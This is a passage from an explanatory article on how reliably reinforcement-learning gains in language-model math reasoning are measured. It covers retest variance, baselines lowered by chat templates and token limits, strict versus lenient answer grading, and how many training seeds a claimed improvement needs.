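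Sampling luck doesn't fully explain the drops either. The published scores of DeepScaleR and FastCuRL were averages over 16 attempts per problem, and the retest averaged over ten. With that many attempts, a drop of 6 or 7 points is about three standard errors. Both groups scored their models with verl, a reinforcement learning library, so one possible explanation is a quirk of that setup. Another is that developers publish whichever checkpoint did best on AIME.

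Open-RS3 dropped even more, from a published 46.7% to an average of 29.7% in the retest. Single runs of these small models typically vary by 5 or 6 points around their average, so the published score is about three standard deviations above the retest average, and luck in one run is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Picking the best of several checkpoints would explain some of it, and so might the hardware, since an Open-RS model's average varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters. The difference between the Open-RS models also disappeared. Open-RS2, with a published score of only 30.0%, averaged 31.3% in the retest, slightly more than Open-RS3.

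### Base models gained more

Reinforcement learning did much better when it started from a base model. The larger benchmarks show this most clearly, because a few lucky problems can't move them far:

| Model | AMC'23 | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 35.8 | 59.7 | 21.4 | 27.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 58.0 | 77.9 | 33.0 | 39.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 59.5 | 83.9 | 31.6 | 47.6 |
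| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.8 | 77.3 | 34.9 | 38.9 |

Both RLVR models scored 10 to 24 points higher than the base model on each of these benchmarks, and all eight gains were significant at the 0.1% level. The paper also reports significant gains for Oat-Zero, LIMR and another SimpleRL-Zoo run, all applied to Qwen2.5-Math models. These results contradict one of the paper's captions, which states that RL-trained methods "do not yield meaningful performance gains".

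A better-founded complaint is that many of the gains only bring a base model to the level of its developer's own instruct model. SimpleRL-Zoo and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, are practically tied in the table. This kind of RLVR adds little for a practitioner who could download the instruct model. It is still an achievement for the method, because the RLVR model reached that level using only questions and final answers, without the additional training data Alibaba used for the instruct model.

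Hochlehnert and colleagues go further and write that instruction tuning often remains superior. Their clearest example is the smallest general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its SimpleRL-Zoo version scored about 4% on both Minerva and OlympiadBench, while the instruct version scored 19.4% and 20.4%. Scores that low might also mean the standard prompt didn't suit the model.

The paper names one exception, Open Reasoner Zero, which beats the instruct model on every benchmark except Minerva. DAPO is a second exception, with a much larger lead. It started from the 32-billion-parameter base model and reached 43.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.7% for the instruct model of the same size. It also led by 28 points on AMC'23, 9 on MATH-500 and 14 on OlympiadBench, and was level on Minerva. The gain of 35 points on AIME is far larger than chance or a modest scoring error would produce.

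### Is DeepScaleR's lead within the noise?

The paper's best-known claim, made in the caption of its opening figure, is that the improvements from recent methods "fall entirely within the variance range" of the small R1 distillation. This suggests that the methods do not significantly outperform it. The figure shows the trained models' gains against boxes representing the distillation's scores across different seeds, temperatures and top-p values.

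This comparison is relevant to a different question from the one in the caption. The boxes show how far a single baseline result can be from the average. Another research group that tests a baseline once, or at an unsuitable temperature, can easily get a score 8 points away from the average, so the figure gives good reason to distrust comparisons that use such a score. But the retest ran both models at their own best settings and compared averages of ten runs, which vary only about a third as much as single runs.

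Single runs of the R1 distillation had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and those of DeepScaleR 6.6. The standard error of the difference between their averages, counting prediction noise only, is therefore

√((4.8² + 6.6²) / 10) = 2.6 points

and DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is 3.2 times as large. The same calculation for two other models gives very different answers:

| Model | Average | Standard deviation of single runs | Lead over the distillation | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors |
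|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is rather uncertain. The paper's appendix lists variances from a larger set of runs, with standard deviations of 6.3 points for the distillation, 5.2 for DeepScaleR and 5.4 for FastCuRL. With these values, DeepScaleR's lead is again 3.2 standard errors, and FastCuRL's is 2.9.

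With ten trained models in the comparison, one or two might look good by luck. If the models are equally good, a difference of at least 3.2 standard errors in either direction has a probability of about 0.14%. A simple and strict correction for making ten comparisons multiplies this by ten, giving 1.4%, which is still significant. For STILL-3 the corrected figure is about 9%, so the case for it is weaker.

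On these 30 problems, DeepScaleR really is better than the model it started from. The Open-RS results fit the caption's description, since neither Open-RS2 nor Open-RS3 leads by even one standard error.

### What the choice of 30 problems adds

For a claim about competition mathematics beyond the AIME of 2024, data noise comes in as well. Nobody can calculate it from averages alone, but Wang's measurements on MATH-500 offer a rough guide: in a paired comparison with one run per model, data noise was at most about half as large as prediction noise. If AIME behaves similarly, data noise adds up to 4.1 points of uncertainty to DeepScaleR's lead, and more runs don't reduce it. The combined standard error is then

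√(2.6² + 4.1²) = 4.8 points

The lead falls from 3.2 standard errors to 1.7, so it is no longer significant by the usual standard. STILL-3's lead falls to 1.4 standard errors and Open-RS2's to 0.5.

A test in the final version of the paper points to the same conclusion. For each problem, the researchers averaged a model's results over all the seeds and subtracted the baseline's average. They then checked whether the 30 differences exceeded zero by more than chance would explain. Because this test treats the problems as a sample, it covers both kinds of noise. DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 was not significant at the 1% level, the weakest level the paper marks. With 30 problems, a one-sided test at that level requires a gain of about 2.5 standard errors, so the true standard error must be at least 3.4 points, which is consistent with the estimate of 4.8.

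Open Reasoner Zero averaged 19.7% on AIME 2024 and its base model 8.0%, with standard deviations between runs of 2.9 and 3.2 points. Counting only prediction noise, the lead is 8.6 standard errors, so rerunning the test would almost never reverse it. Yet this gain also fell short of significance at the 1% level in the paired test. It amounts to three or four of the 30 problems, and a different set of 30 might produce a gain of only one problem, or of seven.

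Missing the 1% significance level on one small benchmark is weak evidence against a gain. By the earlier power calculation, a method that truly adds 10 points would usually miss even the 5% level on AIME 2024, so other benchmarks are needed to judge whether a model improved. For DeepScaleR, they provide strong evidence that it did. Its gain on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 was significant at the 0.1% level, and the paper reports significant gains on other benchmarks too. Open Reasoner Zero's gains on the larger benchmarks clearly show that it improved.

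Bespoke-Stratos, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning, scored 8.0 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2024. That is about the same as DeepScaleR's gain over the distilled model, and neither gain was significant at the 1% level, so a reader who dismisses one as noise has to dismiss the other.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning compared

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude from the retest that SFT on reasoning traces is the more mature and reliable way to improve a model. The basic observation is solid. All six SFT models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged higher than that model on each of the six benchmarks, and the OpenThinker series rose from 30.5% to 53.0% and then 66.7% on AIME 2024 as its developers improved their training data. The pattern was the same at 32 billion parameters, except that Sky-T1 dropped half a point on Minerva.

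(The paper's results list a seventh SFT model, Eurus-2-PRIME, by mistake. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, as the paper's own overview of models correctly records, and they started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It was the weakest of the seven on AIME 2024, so removing it doesn't hurt the case for SFT.)

The retest can't show that SFT is better than RLVR given the same resources. The SFT models were trained on worked solutions from stronger models, in several cases from R1, while an RLVR model such as Open Reasoner Zero had no teacher and had to find the solutions itself. R1 had also acquired much of its skill through reinforcement learning, so part of the SFT gain comes from another developer's reinforcement learning. For a developer with access to a strong teacher, SFT is probably still cheaper.

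The starting models also differ. The 1.5-billion-parameter distillation had already been trained on about 800,000 of DeepSeek's examples before RLVR. A short run on a few thousand problems therefore had less room to improve it than fine-tuning had to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not been trained on such traces. That would explain why RLVR improved base models so much more than it improved the distillation. It would also explain why INTELLECT-2, which applied more reinforcement learning to the strong reasoning model QwQ-32B, scored 75.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 76.3% for QwQ-32B. However, Nemotron-RR is evidence that the distillation could still be improved.

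The retest evaluated finished models that different groups had made for different purposes, typically with one released model per recipe. It was not designed to compare the two training methods fairly, which would require giving both the same starting model, questions and computing budget. A poor score is therefore stronger evidence about the model than about its training algorithm.

The researchers also measured pass@k for k up to 128. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL beat the R1 distillation with one attempt but generally fell slightly behind it with many. Two SFT models, the distillation and OpenThinker3-1.5B, stayed ahead of their starting models at every k. One reading is that RLVR made DeepScaleR and FastCuRL more likely to produce solutions that the distillation could already find, while training on a teacher's traces added new ones. This question is central for Tu and colleagues, who cite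 studies in which base models narrow or close the gap when given as many attempts as the trained model.

The retest is also limited to mathematics and to models with at most 32 billion parameters. R1-Zero is about twenty times that size, so a result for Open-RS3 is not evidence about how R1-Zero would perform.

Within that range, the starting models' scores have held up fairly well. The standardized AIME 2024 scores that Tu and colleagues measured for the R1 distillation and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B are within about 3 points of those from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu then checked a newer set of RL papers, comparing the accuracy each paper reported for its starting model with the official figure or the standardized score from the Hochlehnert retest, which Prabhu also worked on. The discrepancies were large enough to put some of the claimed gains in doubt.

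## Starting models scored below their ability

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), one of the papers with a disputed baseline, reports a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500 for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model on the same problems. A researcher who trains this model to 74% can report a gain of about 25 points using the first baseline, or about 10 using the second.

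A bad test setup often inflates the reported gain because it lowers the starting model's score more than the trained model's. Researchers commonly train and test with the same prompt, length limit and answer checker, so the trained model has had practice in that setup. RLVR rewards whatever gets the checker to accept an answer. If the starting model runs over the length limit or puts its answers in the wrong place, training corrects the habit, and the recovered points add to the reported gain.

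### Settings that move a score

Before generating each token, the software divides the model's raw scores for all possible tokens by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Hochlehnert and colleagues found the 15-point effect of temperature by testing nine models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but less stable results. Yet developers had tested their models at different temperatures, namely 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7.

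The same sweep for top-p moved scores by up to 8 points, with higher values generally better, but chance alone could produce a gap that large. Ten-run averages on AIME have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points, so the best and worst of eleven such averages would typically differ by 5 or 6 points even if top-p had no effect. The 8 points is the largest gap among nine models, so it would be expected to exceed the typical one. Chance can't easily explain the 15-point gap for temperature.

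Changing the hardware moved an Open-RS model's average by up to 8 points and that of the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation by up to 6. Tiny rounding differences between machines can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. This adds error to a comparison, but there is no obvious reason it should favor the trained model. The evaluation framework (the software that supplies the prompt and extracts the answer) is a more likely source of bias, because two frameworks can use different prompts and extraction methods. However, the retest's small comparison of two frameworks found no clear difference.

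The limit on answer length can matter far more than any of these. If a model reaches the limit before it states a result, the answer counts as wrong, however good the working was. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, list two earlier sets of scores for the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, with limits of about 3,000 and 8,000 tokens. The retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues supplies the last row:

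| Token limit | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10.0 | 60.1 |
| 8,000 | 33.3 | 88.1 |
| 32,768 | 52.3 | 94.1 |

The rows also differ in sampling settings, but those could hardly explain a 34-point difference on MATH-500. A short token limit can even reverse a ranking. Oat-Zero, an RLVR model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scores 78 to 80% on MATH-500. The distilled model scores much lower than Oat-Zero with a limit of 3,000 tokens, but about 15 points higher with a limit of 32,768.

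The prompt also affects a starting model's score. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models with the bare question, with the question in the model's chat template, and with the template plus instructions for mathematics. A chat template is a fixed set of special markers that show where the system's instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin and end. Instruct models did best with both the template and the instructions, and clearly worse without the template. Base models can do better without it, so a researcher can easily choose a prompt that lowers a base model's score by accident.

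### Seven papers and their baselines

In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the baselines reported in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. These included one that trained a model on a single example, three that rewarded a model for its own confidence, and *Spurious Rewards*. In most of the papers, the reported baseline was significantly lower than the starting model's official or retested score. In quite a few, even the trained model scored below that.

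Where a paper describes its settings, the essay suggests a cause for the discrepancy: an unsuitable temperature, a short token limit, poor answer extraction, or a prompt without examples. These are educated guesses, because Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the models. They acknowledge that some of the comparisons are uneven. Alibaba tested its base models with few-shot prompts, which put several solved problems before the question, while many of the papers tested trained models with the question alone. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training.

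For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the choice of baseline changes the published gains in *Spurious Rewards* as follows (taking the 49% as exact):

| Reward used in training | Published gain | Score after training | Lead over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 28.8 | 77.8 | 13.5 |
| Agreement with the majority of the model's own answers | 26.5 | 75.5 | 11.2 |
| Correct answer, one training example | 24.4 | 73.4 | 9.1 |
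| Right format only | 16.4 | 65.4 | 1.1 |

The gain from correct answers roughly halves, and the gain from the format reward nearly disappears.

A reader of the essay objected that 49% was believable, since Alibaba's own report gives the base model only 55.4% on MATH with four examples in the prompt. The authors replied that two further papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, had also measured about 64% for this model on MATH-500. They also argued that Alibaba's figure isn't comparable because it is for the full MATH test set. This second point is weaker, because MATH-500 is a random sample of the full set, and a sample of 500 would very rarely differ from it by nine points, or four standard errors. Different test settings are a better explanation for the gap.

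The same reader raised a more serious problem. A better test setup might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, in which case the published gains would be right. Only testing the starting and trained models in the same setup could settle this. The authors agreed that such a test would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. They instead made the narrower claim that if different settings alone can raise accuracy that much, a higher score after training is poor evidence of better reasoning. The reader concluded that the papers had provided too little evidence for their claims, but not that the claims were false.

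For other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the test that the reader wanted exists. Xin and colleagues ran the base model, two RLVR models and Alibaba's instruct model in their own setup, and Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same four in theirs. The MATH-500 scores were:

| Model | Xin setup | Hochlehnert setup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 50.8 | 64.3 | +13.5 |
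| LIMR | 74.8 | 76.5 | +1.7 |
| Oat-Zero | 78.2 | 79.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.2 | 82.9 | −0.3 |

The second setup raised the base model's score a great deal and the others' hardly at all, so LIMR's gain falls from 24.0 points to 12.2 and Oat-Zero's from 27.4 to 15.1. The models in the seven papers might not behave the same way, but this is strong evidence against a uniform 15-point lift. About half of each gain remains, which is evidence against dismissing the gains altogether.

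### The chat template and the base model

Wu and colleagues found one setting that could produce most of such a gap. They gave MATH-500 to several models with and without the official chat template, always taking the most probable token:

| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 82.2 |
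| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 38.8 |

The template lowers the two base models' scores by 22 and 28 points but barely affects the two Qwen instruct models. Averaging over 16 sampled answers gave a similar gap for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 68.5% without the template and 48.8% with it. According to Wu and colleagues, the base models lose more because Alibaba trained the instruct models on conversations in this template, while the base models learned from ordinary text and had not seen the template before the test.

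The templated score of 50.6% is very close to the 50.8% that Xin and colleagues measured with a template and to the 49% in *Spurious Rewards*. Training that starts from there can add more than 20 points by making the model as good inside the template as it already was outside it. When Wu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning, they found that much of the apparent gain did exactly this, with accuracy climbing to roughly the template-free level. (They take it as a sign that the model was recalling leaked problems, which is a separate claim from the one about the template.)

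In the Hochlehnert retest, LIMR scored 76.5% and Oat-Zero 79.4%, which would be gains of about 4 and 7 points over the base model's 72.2%. The scores come from two different test setups, though, and 72.2% is the best of four configurations, so it may slightly overstate the base model's ability. A gain of 4 points on 500 problems is near the limit of what chance could produce, but a gain of 7 points is probably real.

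The template also explains less of the improvement on other benchmarks. On Minerva, removing it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 9.2% to 14.7%. In the retest, the same base model scored 17.3%, and three RLVR models trained from it scored 30 to 35%. Their improvement was therefore more than a return to the template-free score.

### Strict and lenient accuracy

A model can also lose points after it has solved the problem, by writing the answer where the checker doesn't look. To measure this, researchers grade the same outputs twice. Strict accuracy requires the right answer in the required format, such as a box or a pair of tags. Lenient accuracy accepts the right answer anywhere a reasonable search can find it. The strict score is a product:

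strict accuracy = (share of outputs in the required format) × (share of those that are correct)

Training can raise a model's strict score by improving either how often it solves the problems or how often it formats its answers correctly. If a model solves 70% of the problems but formats only a tenth of its answers correctly, its strict score is about 7%. Teaching it only the format raises the score to 70%.

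*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) trained small instruct models with 100 steps of GRPO and tested them on GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 grade-school word problems. A strict grader took the first number after a `####` marker. A lenient grader did the same but used the last number in the output if the marker was missing.

| Starting model and prompt | Strict before | Strict after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
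|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11.1 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| The same, with one example | 55.5 | 72.3 | 16.8 | 3.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 10.2 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| The same, with one example | 39.7 | 43.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 65.6 | 85.4 | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7 | 91.6 | 13.9 | −0.2 |

In the top row, about 60 of the 64 points come from the shrinking gap between the strict and lenient scores. The starting model must have scored at least 70.8% under the lenient grader, but a paper that used only the strict grader would have reported 11.1%. Adding one solved example to the prompt, without any training, raised the strict score to 55.5%.

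Some gain remains under lenient grading. A separate grading program measured the gain in the top row at 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 6.4. That interval accounts for the choice of problems but not for chance variation between training runs. Lenient grading also makes mistakes, because the last number in an output isn't always the model's answer. Chang and colleagues therefore had people read samples of the outputs in three settings. In all three, the gain under strict grading was larger than the gain in answers that the readers judged correct.

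A learned format can also lower the trained model's score. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put its answer after the hash marker 95% of the time when asked to. Chang and colleagues then trained it to put answers in a box and asked again for the hash marker. In four of five training runs, the share fell by 35 to 74 points, nearly always because the model kept using the box. In the other run, it rose by 2.5 points. An evaluator who asks such a model for a different format can score it well below its ability, so a mismatched setup doesn't always inflate the gain.

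### What short training changes inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the formatting change inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, rewarding a correct answer only if it appeared in answer tags or a box, and saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on internal activations from all the checkpoints. This second, simpler network breaks the activations down into thousands of features, few of which are active at any one time. Because they used the same autoencoder throughout, a given feature meant the same thing at step 0 and step 600.

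Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas and the beginnings of new steps. Those that weakened related more to the people, objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

To test whether these features caused the higher score, Du and colleagues added them to the untrained model while it was answering, a technique called steering. If x is the model's internal state at layer 27 of 28, they replaced it with

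x′ = x + α × (sum of the directions of the strengthened features)

where α sets the strength. The results at the best of four strengths, in percent, were:

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Steered, no training | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After training | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Steering did at least as well as training on all three measures. According to the paper's abstract, steering achieved only around 80% of the gain from training, which doesn't follow from these numbers. The published percentages and intervals fit a test of 120 problems, so the gain from training under lenient scoring is four problems and could easily be luck. Under strict scoring the gain is 15 problems, and 53 more answers were correctly formatted. The short training therefore probably taught mostly the format, though we can be much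 less confident that it taught no mathematics.

Longer training had a larger effect. Du and colleagues traced an apparent plateau in the scores to a schedule that gradually reduced the size of the updates. They restarted from the plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps with updates of constant size. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, and 98.3% of answers were in the required format. The paper lists starting values of 5.0% for strict accuracy and 10.8% for formatting, which look like the untrained model's, so the 10.8-point gain in lenient accuracy probably covers all of the training, not just the extra steps. If the test again had 120 problems, the gain is 13 problems, or 1.8 standard errors in an unpaired comparison. A paired comparison would probably show a significant gain, but the paper doesn't report one.

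The internal evidence is also consistent with training having changed more than formatting. Du and colleagues identified a set of features connected with arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model cut lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. Steering the base model could reproduce the formatting habit, but constantly activating the arithmetic features recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain.

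Few-shot examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly matching the 76.0% it reached without examples after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the examples added 9 points and the training added 25. The examples also lowered the trained model's MATH-500 score from 61.4% to 45.0%, so they may have been a poor fit for that benchmark. If so, a better prompt could add more than 9 points.

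### Rewards for format and length

If early training mostly teaches format, a reward for format alone should work almost as well as one for correct answers, at least for a while. Xin and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In one run, the model got a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and in another it got 1 for any answer in the right format that a mathematics program could parse, correct or not.

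The two runs improved together for about 15 steps, when roughly 85% of the total improvement occurred. The format-only run then made hardly any further progress, even after 100 steps. It finished at 72.6% on MATH-500, close to the 72.2% that Wu and colleagues got from the untrained model by leaving out the template. The run with correct answers reached 74.6%. Xin and colleagues trained and tested with a template and started from 50.8%, so most of both gains could come from recovering performance lost to the template.

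They conclude more broadly that reinforcement learning activates knowledge that the model already has. Their results for other models support this only in part. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and an 83-problem AMC set, and the last column divides the format-only gain by the gain from correct answers:

| Starting model | Before | Correct answers | Format only | Share of gain |
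|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 58% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

For the last two models, about half of the improvement depended on knowing which answers were right.

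Xin and colleagues then added a reward for length. If x is the length of an answer as a fraction of the maximum, the length reward is

- 1 − (1 − x/p)² for x up to p,
- 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² for x above p,

with p normally set to 0.5. The reward rises from 0 for an empty answer to 1 at half the maximum length and falls to −1 at the limit, where the software would cut the answer off. An answer in the wrong format can't earn a positive total, whatever its length.

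With both rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for the run rewarded for correct answers. The paper presents this as surpassing the standard method, but the lead consists of two AIME problems, two AMC problems and 2.2 points on MATH-500, all from single runs, and could be due to chance. Even a rough tie is surprising, because the length reward contains no information about mathematics. But it discourages answers that run into the length limit, and a model that loses many points to cut-off answers can gain a lot by finishing in time.

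### Gains outside mathematics

Papers on RLVR sometimes report that a model trained on mathematics also improves on general knowledge or science questions. If the model has learned to box its answers, some of that improvement could come from the box. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much, without training anything. He took released base models and the RLVR models that other groups had trained from them, had each pair answer the same questions, and graded the outputs with two kinds of extractor, the program that finds the answer in the text. Extractors copied from public code supplied the reported gain. A fixed extractor of his own accepted an answer in a box or in an explicit statement such as "the answer is B". Then

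format share = (reported gain − gain with the fixed extractor) / reported gain

On one science question, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its final answer, B, in a sentence, while the RLVR model put it in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that recognizes only boxed answers marked only the RLVR model correct. On 500 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, the measured gain was 30.6 points with this extractor and 9.8 points with the corrected one.

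The main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge). The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one. The format share, the part of the gain that disappeared with the fixed extractor, was therefore 82% (95% interval, 77% to 87%). It was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

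Because the result depends on an extractor that Lyu wrote, he also had two language models read 2,720 of the outputs, without showing them which model had produced each output or what the right answer was. A third model settled their disagreements. With these readings, the format share was 77%. The readings matched the fixed extractor on 98.6% of the answers it found, but they also included answers it had missed, and those were right more often for the trained models.

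The public extractors gave very different results. On the ARC-Challenge outputs from the example, one that also searches the text for letters gave a gain of 1.0 point rather than 30.6. Another, which looks for a line beginning with "Answer:" although the prompt had not requested one, scored the trained model 1.8 points below the base model. Across all combinations of models, benchmarks and prompts, the highest and lowest gains from the same outputs typically differed by 15 points.

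The 82% is not an estimate for any published number, because Lyu used his own prompts and applied box-reading extractors to benchmarks whose developers don't use them. In a pilot with a different prompt, the format share for one pair on MMLU was 31%, compared with 86 to 88% in the main study. The mechanism could still affect published scores, because at least 13 of the 17 out-of-domain multiple-choice results in a survey of recent releases were scored by reading answers out of generated text.

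The result doesn't carry over to MATH-500 and GSM8K either. About 96% of the answers that the fixed extractor found there were in outputs with a box, both before and after training, so extractors that read only the box showed almost no format gain. Missing boxes are therefore unlikely to explain much of these 7-billion-parameter models' gains in mathematics, although the template and the token limit still could. The format share was only 2% (interval −18% to 20%) for DAPO and its 32-billion-parameter base model, the one larger pair with a clear gain. That base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked to, and almost all of the gain remained with the fixed extractor.

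## Differences between training methods: random seeds and faulty baselines

Lyu's extractors and the earlier retests dealt with finished models. Many papers instead claim that a new training method works better than a standard one such as GRPO or SFT. The baseline is then a second model that the same researchers trained with the standard method, and the claim is about what other people can expect if they switch methods. Training one model per method gives a sample of one for each. The comparison also depends on how well the researchers trained the baseline, and they usually have little reason to train it carefully.

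### What rerunning a checkpoint leaves out

The training seed fixes the order of the questions and often the initial values of newly added parameters. In reinforcement learning it also affects which answers the model samples. The model learns from those answers, so a small early difference between two runs can grow. The same recipe run with a different seed therefore produces a different model, with a different true accuracy.

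For one training run, tested K times on the same benchmark,

measured score = method's average + effect of the training seed + test error

and the variance of the measured score is σ²(seed) + σ²(test) / K. More tests shrink only the second term. Suppose training seeds spread the true scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a single test adds prediction noise of 5 points. One test of one model then has a total standard deviation of 6.4 points, ten tests bring it down to 4.3, and a million tests bring it to 4. If two equally good methods get one training run each, their scores will still differ by more than 11 points one time in twenty, however often the researchers test the two models.

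Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the released DeepScaleR model ten times and found that it beats the distilled model it started from. Because all ten tests used the same trained model, they can't show that a second training run with the DeepScaleR recipe would do as well, let alone that the recipe is better than FastCuRL's.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) directly separates test noise from real differences between training runs, though in small game-playing agents and not language models. It trains two kinds of agent in a grid world, using many seeds for each, and re-tests the saved versions. Test noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for one kind and 37% for the other, and real differences between the trained agents accounted for the rest. The shares could be quite different for a language model on AIME, where test noise is large.

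Older branches of reinforcement learning had the same problems some years ago. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in 2018 Henderson and colleagues trained standard algorithms on simulated robots, changed only the random seed, and got learning curves that did not overlap. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues found that several widely cited improvements on Atari games vanished or reversed once they accounted for statistical uncertainty.

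Results from a single seed can be misleading. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), for example, proposes Cue-GRPO, a GRPO variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions, and compares the two on AIME math problems at three training seeds. The main experiment uses seed 42.

| Seed | Pass@1, Cue-GRPO | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@256, Cue-GRPO | Pass@256, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
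| 42 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| 123 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 46.7 | 44.4 |

With seed 42 alone, Cue-GRPO looks better on both measures. With the other two seeds it trails on pass@1, and its lead averages about 0.1 points over all three. Its pass@256 lead holds with all three seeds, at 2.3 to 4.4 points, and pass@256 is the measure that a method encouraging varied solutions should improve.

### How many training runs a claim needs

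If each method gets n training runs with a seed-to-seed standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Miller's power formula carries over, with training runs in place of questions: for 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference Δ has to be 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this formula to his own experiments on one or a few graphics cards, where σ was about 5 points. Detecting a true difference of 5 points takes about 16 runs per method, compared with 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Verma says that almost nobody trains a hundred models to support a 2-point gain, and that before he did this calculation, most of his own small gains didn't meet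 the standard either.

The answer is extremely sensitive to σ:

| True difference | Runs per method, σ = 5 | σ = 2 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 points | 44 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 points | 99 | 16 | 4 |

(The smallest entries are too optimistic. The formula treats σ as known, and someone with two or three runs has to estimate it from those runs.)

The σ in the formula should be only the spread between independent training runs. Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of a single run or the sampling error of the benchmark, both of which are easier to obtain. He adds that reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs. In one of his comparisons, models with weights compressed to 4 bits had about a third of the seed-to-seed spread of uncompressed models, which cut the required runs from 56 to about 7.

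Verma's 5-point figure does not apply to every experiment. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports three paired seeds for GRPO and a new method called VEPO, at two model sizes. The standard deviations between seeds were only 0.4 to 0.6 points, partly because each score was an average over six benchmarks with 32 attempts per problem. VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with the smaller model and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 with the larger. Three pairs are enough here, and applying the 99-run figure to every 2-point gain would wrongly dismiss this one.

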